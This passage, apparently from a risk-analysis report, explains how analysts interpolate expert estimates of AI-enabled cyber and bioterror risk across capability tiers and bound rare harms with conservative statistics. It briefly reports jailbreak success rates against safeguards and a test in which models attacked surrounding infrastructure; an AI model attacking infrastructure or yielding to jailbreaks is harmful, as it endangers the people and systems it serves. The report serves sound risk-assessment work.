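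Joining the anchor points with straight lines leaves a corner at each one. Analysts can get a smooth curve by using cubics instead, but an ordinary cubic can fall even when the points don't. If the slope at each of the pilot's middle points is the average of the slopes of the straight lines on either side, the curve rises to 36.9% shortly after the one-hour mark. It then drops below 35.7% before reaching the third task.

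Fritsch and Carlson's monotone cubic interpolation prevents this by adjusting the curve's slope at each point. Where two neighbouring points have the same value, it sets the slope at both to zero. For every other pair, it divides the slope at each end by the slope of the straight line between the points. If the squares of the two ratios add up to more than 9, it shrinks both slopes until the sum is 9, which is enough to stop the curve from falling.

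On the pooled pilot data, this curve gives 39.8% at 180 minutes, nearly two percentage points below the straight line. This is because pooling made the second and third values equal, which forces the curve to leave the third point with a slope of zero. A dip of 0.6 percentage points therefore affects the estimate for models well beyond it. The method also passes through every point exactly, as if the experts had made no errors, and the smooth result can appear to rest on more than five numbers.

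A logistic curve doesn't have to pass through the points. Analysts convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and fit a straight line. For the pilot's five averages, ordinary least squares gives

log-odds = −0.930 + 0.00367 × minutes.

In the fitted curve, each extra hour of solve time multiplies the odds of success by about 1.25, and the probability of success at 180 minutes is 43.3%. Because the slope is positive, the curve never falls, so the estimates don't need to be pooled first. The curve also has only two parameters, which limits the influence of any one outlying estimate. However, it matches the experts' estimates less closely, giving 31.5% at 42 minutes where they gave 36.0%.

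The logistic curve also assumes that the probability runs from 0% for very weak models to 100% for very strong ones. But criminals already succeed 25% of the time without a model, and obstacles that no model removes could keep their success rate well below 100%. Analysts can add a floor and a ceiling, though they then have to fit four parameters to five data points, which leaves almost no data to check whether the curve has the right shape.

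For rare harms, the choice between fitting probabilities and fitting log-odds matters more. The biosecurity experts in the previous section put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models matched top virologists. Halfway between those points, a straight line in probability gives 0.9% and one in log-odds gives 0.67%. At low probabilities, the first method adds the same amount of risk at each step and the second multiplies the risk by the same factor, but two anchor points aren't enough to tell which is right.

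Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible curves, and revise it using the data. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) describes a simple version for treatments whose effect changes over time. The method divides the total effect into shares, one for each step, that can't be negative and must add up to one, so a rising curve can never turn down. The prior on these shares can be the same for every step or, as in that paper's analyses, give more weight to a large jump in the first half. The model in *Bayesian non-parametric ordinal regression under a monotonicity constraint* (Saarela, Rohrbeck and Arjas, 2020) is more flexible and can approximate a monotone curve of any shape.

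The result is a range of plausible curves, which shows analysts how uncertain the estimate is at each level. But where data are missing, the prior determines the estimate, so the estimate can change without any new evidence. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of some harm at 0.1% for models below High and 5% for Critical ones, and nobody has an estimate for High. If every value between 0.1% and 5% is equally likely, the expected probability for High is 2.55%. If every value is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, it is 1.25%. If the developer then adds an unrated tier between High and Critical, a prior that spreads the expected rise evenly over the three steps gives about 1.7% for High.

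For the pilot, Murray and colleagues used Bayesian interpolation with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which randomly samples possible curves in proportion to how probable each is, given the prior and the data. They wanted to avoid overfitting to so few points and to give less weight to estimates on which the experts disagreed. They offer the curve as an illustration of the trend, not as a source of precise probabilities.

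Giving less weight to disputed estimates can have a large effect. The experts' answers had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points for the easiest task and 18.6 for the hardest, so the common rule of weighting an estimate by the inverse of its variance would count the easiest task about 180 times as much as the hardest. That rule is reasonable when estimates of the same quantity differ only by random error, but these experts disagreed about whether puzzles resemble attacks. This disagreement matters most for the hardest tasks, which would hardly affect the curve.

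### The choice of horizontal axis

Isotonic regression uses only the order of the tasks, so it gives the same fitted values whether the solve times are in minutes, logarithms or ranks. But every method for filling the gaps between the fitted values uses the distances between solve times, which change with the scale. At 180 minutes, a model is 47% of the way from the third anchor point to the fourth on an ordinary time axis and 56% of the way on a logarithmic one, where each doubling of time covers the same distance.

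| Method | Estimate at 180 minutes, time axis | Estimate at 180 minutes, log-time axis |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, then straight lines | 41.6% | 42.6% |
| Pooling, then monotone cubic | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| Centered isotonic regression | 43.2% | 45.1% |
| Logistic curve | 43.3% | 46.6% |

Switching between the time and log-time axes changes the result by one percentage point for straight lines and by more than three for the logistic curve. The logistic curve's results differ far more beyond the last anchor point. For example, the hardest task in Cybench took the fastest team 24 hours. For a model that could solve it, the logistic curve gives 99% on the time axis and 62% on the log-time axis.

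One way to choose an axis is to hide an anchor point and predict it from its neighbours. With straight lines between the original averages, predictions for the three middle points are off by 6.5, 5.5 and 0.5 percentage points on the time axis, and by 3.7, 8.1 and 3.0 on the log-time axis. The time axis is slightly more accurate overall, but the log-time axis is more accurate for the 42-minute task, and three comparisons are too few to choose between the axes.

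Deciding where a model belongs on the axis can cause a larger error than choosing the axis. Murray and colleagues cite two evaluations that both included GPT-4o and o1-preview. In the first, by Cybench's creators, no model working without guidance solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes. In the second, the UK's AI Security Institute used its own software to help the models work through the tasks, and every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken people up to 32 minutes. On the straight-line curve, 11 minutes corresponds to 28.0% and 32 minutes to 33.2%, a difference of about five percentage points that comes from how the evaluators ran the test.

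Tiers on their own give only an order, so "halfway between High and Critical" has no meaning. Analysts can therefore justify only a step function, which assigns one value to each tier and jumps at the thresholds. Statisticians treat ordinal data similarly. *A constrained regression model for an ordinal response with ordinal predictors* (2018) gives each category its own effect and can require the effects to run in one direction. This is a compromise between ignoring the order and treating the categories as numbers.

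An analyst using a step function still has to choose a probability for each tier. Suppose experts estimate the yearly chance of harm at 0.1% for a model that has only just reached High and 5% for one that has only just reached Critical. If risk never falls with capability, the risk from a High model is somewhere between the two. A cautious analyst would use 5% for every High model, while 0.1% would be right only for the weakest.

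Murray and colleagues use steps in their later cyber models. Each factor has a separate value for each benchmark task the experts considered. An analyst assigns an AI model to one of those tasks, or spreads it over several if the model's level is uncertain.

To fit anything finer than steps, analysts need a scale from another source. Task length is the easiest to understand because minutes are the same unit on every test. But a task can take a long time because it is tedious, and the fastest team's time is a poor guide to how long most people would need. Some benchmarks also have no completion times. For BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty in four ways, then combined the rankings by giving each task points for its position. The result is another ordinal scale, which orders the tasks but doesn't measure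 how much harder one is than another.

Experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. This result is hard to interpret because the two benchmarks lack a common axis. BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or its five tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty.

Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, can put two tests on one scale if some of the same AI models take both. They assign each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. In the simplest version, the AI model solves the task with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)), so it succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty. SaferAI's rule that a model must solve a task nine times in ten requires an ability 2.2 units above the difficulty. Because the method predicts probabilities, it can also handle an AI model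 that passes a hard task and fails an easier one.

However, the distances on this axis depend on the formula. A researcher could stretch the top half of the scale, change the formula to match, and predict the same test results. Even if everyone accepts the usual formula, equal steps in the ability to solve tasks may not be equal steps in the ability to cause harm.

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one general score. It stays useful after models have mastered any single benchmark, so old anchor points can remain on the same axis as new models. But two models with the same score can have very different strengths, and one that excels at mathematics may be much less useful to a hacker than one that excels at finding security flaws. An index built only from cyber tasks would be more informative about cyber risk, if there were enough good tasks.

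Murray and colleagues link each factor to a single benchmark, partly to save the experts' time, and leave combining several benchmarks to future work. With two benchmarks of five levels each, experts would have to consider 25 combinations instead of five levels.

### When a more capable model may be less dangerous

All these methods assume that risk doesn't fall as capability rises. The argument for this is simple when people misuse a model. If two attackers have the same skills and face the same defences, but one has a model that can do everything the other's can and more, that attacker can always copy what the other does and so should be at least as likely to succeed.

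This argument requires the stronger model to have all the weaker one's abilities. SaferAI's method assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can also solve every easier one, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that models may not pass tasks in the same order. If one model is better at writing malware and another at deceiving employees, neither is more capable in every way, and a single curve can't describe them both.

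Attackers also have to know when to trust the model. A criminal who relies on faulty code may waste weeks or get caught, so it is plausible that AI sometimes hinders attackers. Estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts implied that 2025 AI reduced the risk in two of the nine cyber scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, though the width of their ranges explains part of this. Skilled attackers would soon stop using a tool that made them less effective, so any such dip in risk should be small and confined to weak models.

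The human experts gave rising estimates, but this is only weak evidence for the assumption, because the wording of the question and the order of the tasks both encouraged them to do so.

When a model causes harm on its own, the argument about options doesn't apply, because the outcome depends on the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Astra, for example, behaved better than the less capable Sol in OpenAI's test of attacks on surrounding infrastructure. A curve for this kind of harm needs a separate estimate of behaviour for each model.

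Even for misuse, the assumption can fail when the more capable model has stronger safeguards. Suppose attackers succeed 25% of the time without a model, 40% with full access to a weaker model and 60% with full access to a stronger one. Suppose also that 41% of attackers get the weaker model's help and 8.5% get the stronger one's, figures taken from the jailbreak results for Sol and Astra. The success rate is then 25 + 0.41 × 15, or 31%, with the weaker model and 25 + 0.085 × 35, or 28%, with the stronger one. The stronger model is therefore less dangerous, but if someone stole its weights, the success rate could rise to 60%.

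Restricting who can use the model, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, has a similar effect. It should leave fewer potential attackers with access than a general release of a weaker model would.

It is therefore better to fit the curve for attackers with full access, as SaferAI does, and account for safeguards afterwards. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets access. That probability has to multiply the uplift, not the whole success rate, because multiplying the stronger model's 60% success rate by 0.085 gives about 5%, far below the 25% that attackers achieve with no model.

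Defenders can use capable models too, but SaferAI's cyber risk models leave out their response, partly because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Suppose a model finds a share q of the flaws in a program. The program's maker runs the model first and fixes every flaw it finds, then attackers run the same model and search independently. The risk depends on the share of flaws that attackers find and the maker missed, which is q × (1 − q). This share rises from 21% for a model that finds 30% of flaws to a peak of 25% for one that finds half, then falls to 16% for one that finds 80%.

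If the maker fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the share becomes q × (1 − q ÷ 2). The results are 25.5%, 37.5% and 48%, so the risk keeps rising. In this example, risk can start to fall with capability only if makers fix more than half of what they find before attackers get the model. Many systems run for years without updates, so a curve that never falls seems a reasonable default for them. It is a less safe assumption for software whose maker has early access to the model and can update every copy within days. Either way, the curve applies to one set of defences, and analysts have to fit it again when those change.

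### One curve for two camps

A curve can satisfy every condition so far and still not represent anyone's view. The average curve for the pilot combines three experts from the more worried Group A with two from the more cautious Group B. Suppose a developer wanted to act once the chance of success reached 50%. The average curve, drawn with straight lines, reaches 50% at a solve time of about 4 hours 20 minutes. Group A's own curve reaches it at about 3 hours 10 minutes, while Group B's is still at 38% for the hardest task tested. Group A would therefore think the developer had acted more than an hour of solve time too late, and Group B would see no good reason to act.

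Averaging experts' estimates can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose each of five experts expects the chance of success to jump from 25% to 75% at a single task, but each picks a different one of the five tasks. The average rises by ten points at every task, from 35% at the first to 75% at the last. A developer who saw only that average would expect the danger to grow gradually, with time to react, even though all five experts expect a sudden jump.

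## Bounding the probability when harms are few or unobserved

Analysts who don't trust any of these curves can still use the order of the tiers. The probability for a level between two anchor points must lie between the probabilities at those points. Above the highest anchor point, the order sets no upper limit below 100%, so it is least useful for the models that worry people most, new ones more capable than any the experts considered.

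If users and safeguards are the same, an upper limit on the probability of harm for one tier also applies to every lower tier, and a lower limit applies to every higher tier. For example, if Critical models cause the harm with a probability of at most 2% a year, the probability for High models can't exceed 2% either. An upper limit for the top tier would be the most useful, but models reach that tier last, so it has the shortest record.

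### What quiet years can prove

Statisticians can put an upper limit on the probability of a harm that has never happened. If the chance of the harm is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes such a record 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Chatbots built on language models have been in wide public use for about four years. If they contributed to no catastrophe of a given kind in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the annual probability of one is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%.

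| Years without the harm | Upper bound on the yearly probability | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the bound at roughly 3 ÷ n. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3.

Few people would put the yearly chance of a catastrophe near 53%. The bound is that high because the formula uses only the number of quiet years. As Salako and Zhao explain, 95% confidence in a classical claim of this kind means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all its tests. It doesn't mean that the risk is 95% likely to be below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely high risks were to begin with.

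Counting shorter periods doesn't tighten the bound. A year without harm contains 365 days without harm, which gives a bound of 0.8% a day, but that compounds to 95% a year, the same bound as before.

Developers can run thousands of tests in a week, but the tests measure how often safeguards or models fail rather than how often harm occurs. If 2,995 attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the chance of success per attempt. If the chance were 0.1%, attackers who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Fewer tests give a looser bound. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in OpenAI's test of that behaviour, but if OpenAI ran the test 100 times, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

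Nuclear engineers use the same formula to decide how many times to run a computer model of a reactor. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) gives 59 as the usual number. With 59 runs, there is a 95% chance that the highest result exceeds the true 95th percentile. This is a modest standard, since one outcome in 20 may still be worse than that percentile.

Testing can't feasibly demonstrate much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that the classical methods require impractical amounts of testing. Reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the faults developers have already found and fixed, can't remove that requirement, they found. Supporting aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours with 95% confidence, for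 example, would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also treat the necessary amount of testing as infeasible.

### The worst case behind a confident claim

Most of the evidence about a rare harm comes from sources such as analysis of the system, expert judgment and experience with similar systems, rather than from records of the harm itself. Assessors can summarise this evidence in a statement such as "we are 95% confident that the yearly probability is at most 0.1%". *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely make safety claims with certainty and so need a formal way to handle their confidence.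 It introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the worst conclusion consistent with what the assessors have stated.

Suppose the assessors are 1 − x confident that the probability of harm is at most y. They haven't said how far below y it might be, or how high it could go if they are wrong. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if they are right and 1 if they are wrong. The overall probability of harm is then

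(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If the assessors have 95% confidence in a probability of 0.1%, x is 0.05 and y is 0.001, so the overall probability is 5.1%. This is 51 times the claimed 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Lowering y to one in a million would still leave the overall probability at about 5%. To support an overall probability of 0.1%, the assessors could claim 99.95% confidence in a probability of 0.05%, a much bolder claim.

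The assessors may object that harm wouldn't be certain even if they were wrong. If they can defend a ceiling on the probability of harm in that case, they can add it to the calculation. For example, if they are sure the probability can't exceed 5%, because 5% is an upper limit for a higher tier, the worst case becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. Knowing the order of the tiers reduces the result about fifteenfold. This reduction depends on a firm ceiling, which an average of expert estimates doesn't provide.

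How large x should be depends on how often such assessments fail. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a thorough assessment can be. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini writes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", and stresses that his point isn't about wickedness. If one comparable assessment in 20 turned out to be wrong, 5% would be a sensible starting point for x. A developer that claimed 99.95% confidence would then have to explain why its own assessment was 100 times less likely to be wrong.

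### Adding quiet years to the claim

Assessors can combine this partial confidence with the record of past harms. Let θ be their confidence, before seeing the record, that the risk is zero. After n years with no recorded harm, they want to know how confident they can be that the yearly probability of harm is at most a limit b.

A system with zero risk always produces a quiet record. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, does the most damage to the claim if the true risk is just above b. Such a risk breaks the limit, but produces n quiet years more often than any higher risk would, with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the lowest possible confidence is

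θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This is a special case of a theorem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), which applies to assessors who are θ confident that the risk is below some small value, possibly zero. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proves a version that allows for recorded failures. The proof starts with any probability distribution that fits the assessor's beliefs and replaces it with a three-point distribution that gives the same confidence. It then shows that some two-point distribution always gives less confidence, and finds the one that gives the least.

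Suppose the assessors are 70% confident that the risk of harm is zero, and put the other 30% on a risk just over the limit of 1% a year. After four years without harm, their confidence that the risk is within the limit is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.99⁴), or 70.8%. It rises by less than one percentage point because a risk of just over 1% would also produce four years without harm 96% of the time. The assessors would need 209 years without harm to reach 95% confidence. If they had started with 70% confidence in a risk of at most 0.1%, instead of zero, four years without harm would still bring them to 70.8%.

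The same four years have a much larger effect on the expected probability of harm in the next year. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, derived an upper bound on this figure for robots that had never failed catastrophically:

(1 − θ) ÷ [θ(n + 1)] × [n ÷ (n + 1)]ⁿ.

With 70% confidence in zero risk and no record, the worst case is a 30% chance of harm, because the risk could be 1 if it isn't zero. The formula gives 3.5% after four years without harm and 0.8% after 20. The 30% came from the possibility of a near-certain yearly catastrophe, which a few years without harm make implausible. But those few years can't distinguish a 1% risk from zero. If the starting confidence in zero risk were 50% instead of 70%, the figure after 20 years would be 1.8%.

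An assessor therefore has to settle on the question before looking for the worst case. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that the same prior beliefs can be conservative for one claim but not for another.

### Tests that resemble one another

Every formula so far relies on the years or tests being independent. Salako and Zhao examined whether this assumption is necessary, using a model with a second unknown, λ, which is the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals the ordinary failure probability, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, outcomes cluster. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a system that fails one time in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, however many it takes.

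Assessors who allow for even a small chance that test outcomes are positively correlated may become less confident as successes accumulate. In one example, Salako and Zhao gave three imaginary assessors a 5% suspicion of such correlation. Each assessor's confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the system almost never fails, but also that the tests are too easy or the checking procedure misses failures.

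The fall to zero comes from worst-case reasoning and disappears if the assessor gives zero risk some probability θ. Confidence then keeps rising, but Salako and Zhao show that it can't exceed θ ÷ [θ + (1 − b)φ], where b is the risk limit and φ is the probability that outcomes are positively correlated. If θ is 70%, b is 1% and φ is 5%, the ceiling is 93.4%. To get past it, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as an independent check that the tests are hard enough.

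A few failures can help an assessor become confident in a system. If the system fails early and then succeeds for a long time, the outcomes can't all be copies of the first one. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then approach certainty, although the assessor needs many more successes to make up for the failures. Noticing an early failure also suggests that the checking procedure works.

Safeguard tests for AI models can easily have this problem. If a developer trains a model to refuse a certain style of request and then tests it on thousands of requests in that style, the results will be nearly identical. The thousandth refusal adds almost no evidence beyond the first, and an attacker may use a different style.

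### After the first failure

Salako and Muhammad calculated how much testing software needs when some tests fail. In one of their examples, the software must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who initially considers every failure probability equally likely needs to see 4,602 successes in a row.

Salako and Muhammad then kept only that assessor's beliefs about how likely the failure probability was to be below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. The table shows how much testing the assessor needs in total in the worst case consistent with those three likelihoods.

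| Failures seen | Demands needed, every value equally likely | Demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

If testing produces no failures, the worst case requires ten times as much of it. The difference comes entirely from the assessor's assumptions about values within each of the three ranges, and there may be no evidence for those assumptions.

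In some cases, no amount of testing is enough after one failure. In this example, that happens if the assessor raises the upper boundary from one in 10,000 to anything above about one in 4,600. In the worst case, all the probability in the lowest range sits at exactly zero, which a single failure rules out. The remaining probability can then sit at or above the upper boundary, which is too high to meet the requirement, and no number of successes can move it below that boundary.

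The collapse is even more complete for an assessor whose only stated belief is 70% confidence in zero risk. A single failure rules out zero risk, and since the assessor has stated no other belief, the system might fail nearly every time. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the result only shows what the assessor's evidence has not ruled out. Their reply is fair, and it also means that anyone who bases a safety claim on zero risk should state in advance what they would believe if the risk turned out not to be zero.

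*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares the conservative method with a study by RAND, a research organisation. RAND had used classical statistics to work out how many miles self-driving cars must drive to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. If the cars have caused 43 fatal accidents, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. If they have caused none, it requires substantially fewer miles than RAND's method, because the assessors started with some confidence that the cars were very safe and the record supports it.

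Developers usually change a system after a serious failure, which makes it hard to decide which failures to count. Zhao and colleagues note that such changes make the failure data obsolete, so assessors effectively collect only failure-free data. But an assessor who discards each failure once it is fixed will always have a record with no failures. Suppose a harm occurs in the second of 20 years and the developer fixes the cause. Counting only the 18 years since then gives an upper bound of 15.3% a year, while counting all 20 years and the one event gives 21.6%. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that favours the more cautious option of counting the failure and assuming the fix changed nothing. A company that retrains its model after an incident has an incentive to discard the failure instead.

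### Whether AI models meet the assumptions

Conservative Bayesian methods grew out of work on systems, such as reactor shutdown systems, that stay much the same for years and respond to a fairly stable set of demands. AI models change far more often. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model of correlated tests can't represent software updates that remove or accidentally add faults.

A four-year record without the harm combines many language models, most of them much weaker than the latest. If risk rises with capability, that record does not bound the risk from the latest model. If a model has been in use for only three months without causing the harm, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability of harm is 1 − 0.05⁴, or 99.999%.

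Engineers sometimes apply evidence from an old system to a new one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies claims such as "proven in use" and "at least equivalent", which people make when they seek approval for critical systems. Such an argument can work for a replacement shutdown system that is at least as reliable as the old one. For an AI model in a higher capability tier, the developer would have to show that better safeguards outweigh the greater harm the model could do. A long record without observed harm carries over more easily from a stronger model to a weaker one, provided the weaker model has equally good safeguards and similar users.

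The users can also change. If a developer first gives a model to a few vetted testers and later opens it to the public, the record from the first period is weak evidence about the second. Attackers also share methods, so one success can lead to a burst of others. Years without harm may have a common cause too, such as a lack of capable groups that wanted to try. Both patterns make years less independent than the formulas assume.

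These methods work only if tests match real use. Salako and Zhao require each test case to be as likely in testing as in operation. This requirement can be met for a shutdown system, but it is much harder to meet for safeguards against attackers, who look for weak points. Skilled testers can imitate attackers, but the result then applies to people of similar skill who make a similar effort.

A year with no recorded harm may still contain harm that nobody traced to a model. If investigators would recognise a model's role only half the time, the record bounds only the probability of recognised harm, and the bound for all harm is twice as high. Twenty years with no recorded harm would then give a bound of 27.8% instead of 13.9%.

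Starting with some confidence that the risk is zero is also harder to justify for AI. Salako and Zhao consider it possible that a simple reactor protection system has no faults, but not that self-driving software has none, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Zero uplift is believable for a weak model that can't help with any step of an attack, but would be hard to justify for a model that its developer rates Critical. Zero total risk isn't believable, because the total includes attackers who succeed without a model.

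### What caution costs

Caution added at each step of an estimate multiplies across the steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the best estimate of the chance of success at each is 0.3, given success at the previous steps. To be safe, an assessor uses an upper bound of 0.6 for each step instead. The best estimate for the whole attack is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, while the product of the upper bounds is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Doubling the probability at each step makes the result 32 times as large, and with ten steps it would be 1,024 times as large.

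Multiplying the bounds doesn't preserve their level of confidence. If each of the five bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%, so the assessor can guarantee only 75% confidence that all five hold. To guarantee 95%, each bound would need 99% confidence, which would push it above 0.6. In practice, the true product is probably far below 7.8%, because reaching that figure would take high values at nearly every step. A Monte Carlo simulation that uses the full range of values for each step lets the assessor apply caution once, to the final result.

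Ranking harms by their bounds is also misleading, because the harm with the shortest record tends to come first. If one harm has not occurred in 20 years of records and another has not occurred in four, their bounds are 13.9% and 53% a year, even if both have a true probability of 1% a year. A developer that compared these bounds would spend its money on preventing the second harm, although the only known difference between the two is the length of their records. If the short record were the only reason for the second harm's higher bound, the developer would do better to pay for research on that harm.

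Defenders of conservative methods reply that a bound doesn't have to be a good estimate, because it is meant for a pass-or-fail decision. Salako and Muhammad describe the assessor as choosing whether to accept or reject the software, based on whether even the worst possible value would be acceptable. If the limit for the five-step attack is 10%, the software passes because the bound is 7.8%, and the best estimate of 0.24% doesn't affect the decision. If the limit is 1%, the software fails because the assessor hasn't yet shown that the risk is below 1%, though it may be.

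This resolves the complaint about rankings, but two problems remain. The first is that chance affects whether a system passes when there are few data. Pál and Makai drew four samples of 100 simulated results from the same distribution, whose true 95th percentile was 27.7. The upper confidence limits for that percentile were 33, 38, 36 and 53. With a safety limit of 40, the system would have passed on three samples and failed on the fourth.

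The other problem arises only with records as short as those for AI. A bound of 53% a year exceeds any limit that a government might plausibly set for a catastrophe, so the test would reject even the safest model. A developer can pass only by adding other evidence, and the outcome depends mainly on how much confidence that evidence justifies. In the example with five steps, a reviewer would learn more from asking why the bound for each step is 0.6 than from checking the multiplication.

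## Combining the parts into an annual probability of harm

The curve for SaferAI's malware pilot gives the chance that a criminal group gets through one step of one attack. It leaves out how many groups try, how often they try, whether the rest of the attack works and how much damage follows. To get an annual figure, analysts multiply these together:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

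Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, and all the steps other than malware succeed in 10% of attempts. If a model raises success at the malware step from 25% to 58%, as the pilot's experts estimated on average for the most capable model they considered, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 2.5 to 5.8 a year. If one successful attack in 1,000 does at least $1 billion of damage, the expected number of attacks that damaging rises from 0.0025 to 0.0058 a year.

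These last figures are rates, or expected numbers of events, so they can exceed 1. If the events are independent, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−rate). At rates this small, the probability almost equals the rate, so it rises from 0.25% to 0.58%. If one attack in ten were that costly, the rates would be 0.25 and 0.58, and the probabilities would be 22% and 44%.

Repeating the calculation for every size of loss gives an exceedance-probability curve, which shows how likely losses are to exceed each amount. The US National Academies' *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* (2008) calls these curves a useful way to capture what experts know about a risk, but warns they are much easier to build for natural disasters and chemical accidents than for bioterrorism.

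### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) applies the chain to epidemics deliberately caused by individuals or very small groups. Righetti considers what would follow if AI crossed two capability thresholds. AI crosses the first if a randomised trial finds that it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a set laboratory task within three months. It crosses the second if it helps such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

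Righetti estimates that crossing both would raise the annual probability of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), before any new safeguards. The table lists the estimates behind these figures, with arrows marking the ones AI changes.

| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
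| Success in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Success at practical obstacles outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Without AI, the first column gives 150,000 × 20% × 65%, or 19,500 capable people, who make about 0.0059 attempts a year between them. The other columns add 0.0016 and 0.0003, for a total of 0.0077. Righetti puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at 20%, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.15%. The same calculation with AI gives 1.1%.

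Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", but the figures in it are success rates. The detailed estimates give 65% and 26% as chances of success, and the published result fits only that reading. If 65% and 26% were the chances of failure, the annual probability with AI would be about 2.7%. (The executive summary also prints 33% where the later tables have 26%.)

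The rounded figures come close to the published results but need not match them exactly. Righetti gives a range for each quantity, runs 100,000 simulations that draw a value from every range, and reports the median result. The median of a total can differ from the total of the medians. For instance, suppose each of three groups independently has a 30% chance of posing a high risk and otherwise poses none. The median risk for each group is zero, but there is a 66% chance that at least one group poses a high risk, so the median total is high. Righetti's medians for the annual chance of an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the three groups, which add up to 0.5%, while the median for all three together is 1%.

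The mean matters more than the median for a decision, as it did in pooling experts' estimates of rare events. If Righetti's ranges are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the means are about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it, both well over double the headline figures.

### Which assumptions produce the increase

The trial bears directly on only one number in the table, the graduates' success rate in the laboratory. Raising that rate from 1% to 11% and changing nothing else raises the annual probability from 0.15% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups in the laboratory, which brings the annual probability to 0.68%. The rest of the rise to 1.1% comes from assuming that people without a biology PhD would try twice as often once they were more likely to succeed.

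The planning threshold changes nothing in the table. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the people who become capable in the laboratory. That may be right, but it means an AI system that crossed only the laboratory threshold might get nearly the same estimate as one that crossed both.

Adding the trial's full gain of 10 percentage points to the graduates' success rate may also overstate AI's effect. Righetti estimates that only about 32% of people who spend a month on an attempt would persist for three months, the length of the trial. If the gain applied only to them, the success rate would rise by about 3 points, and the annual probability with AI would be 0.7%.

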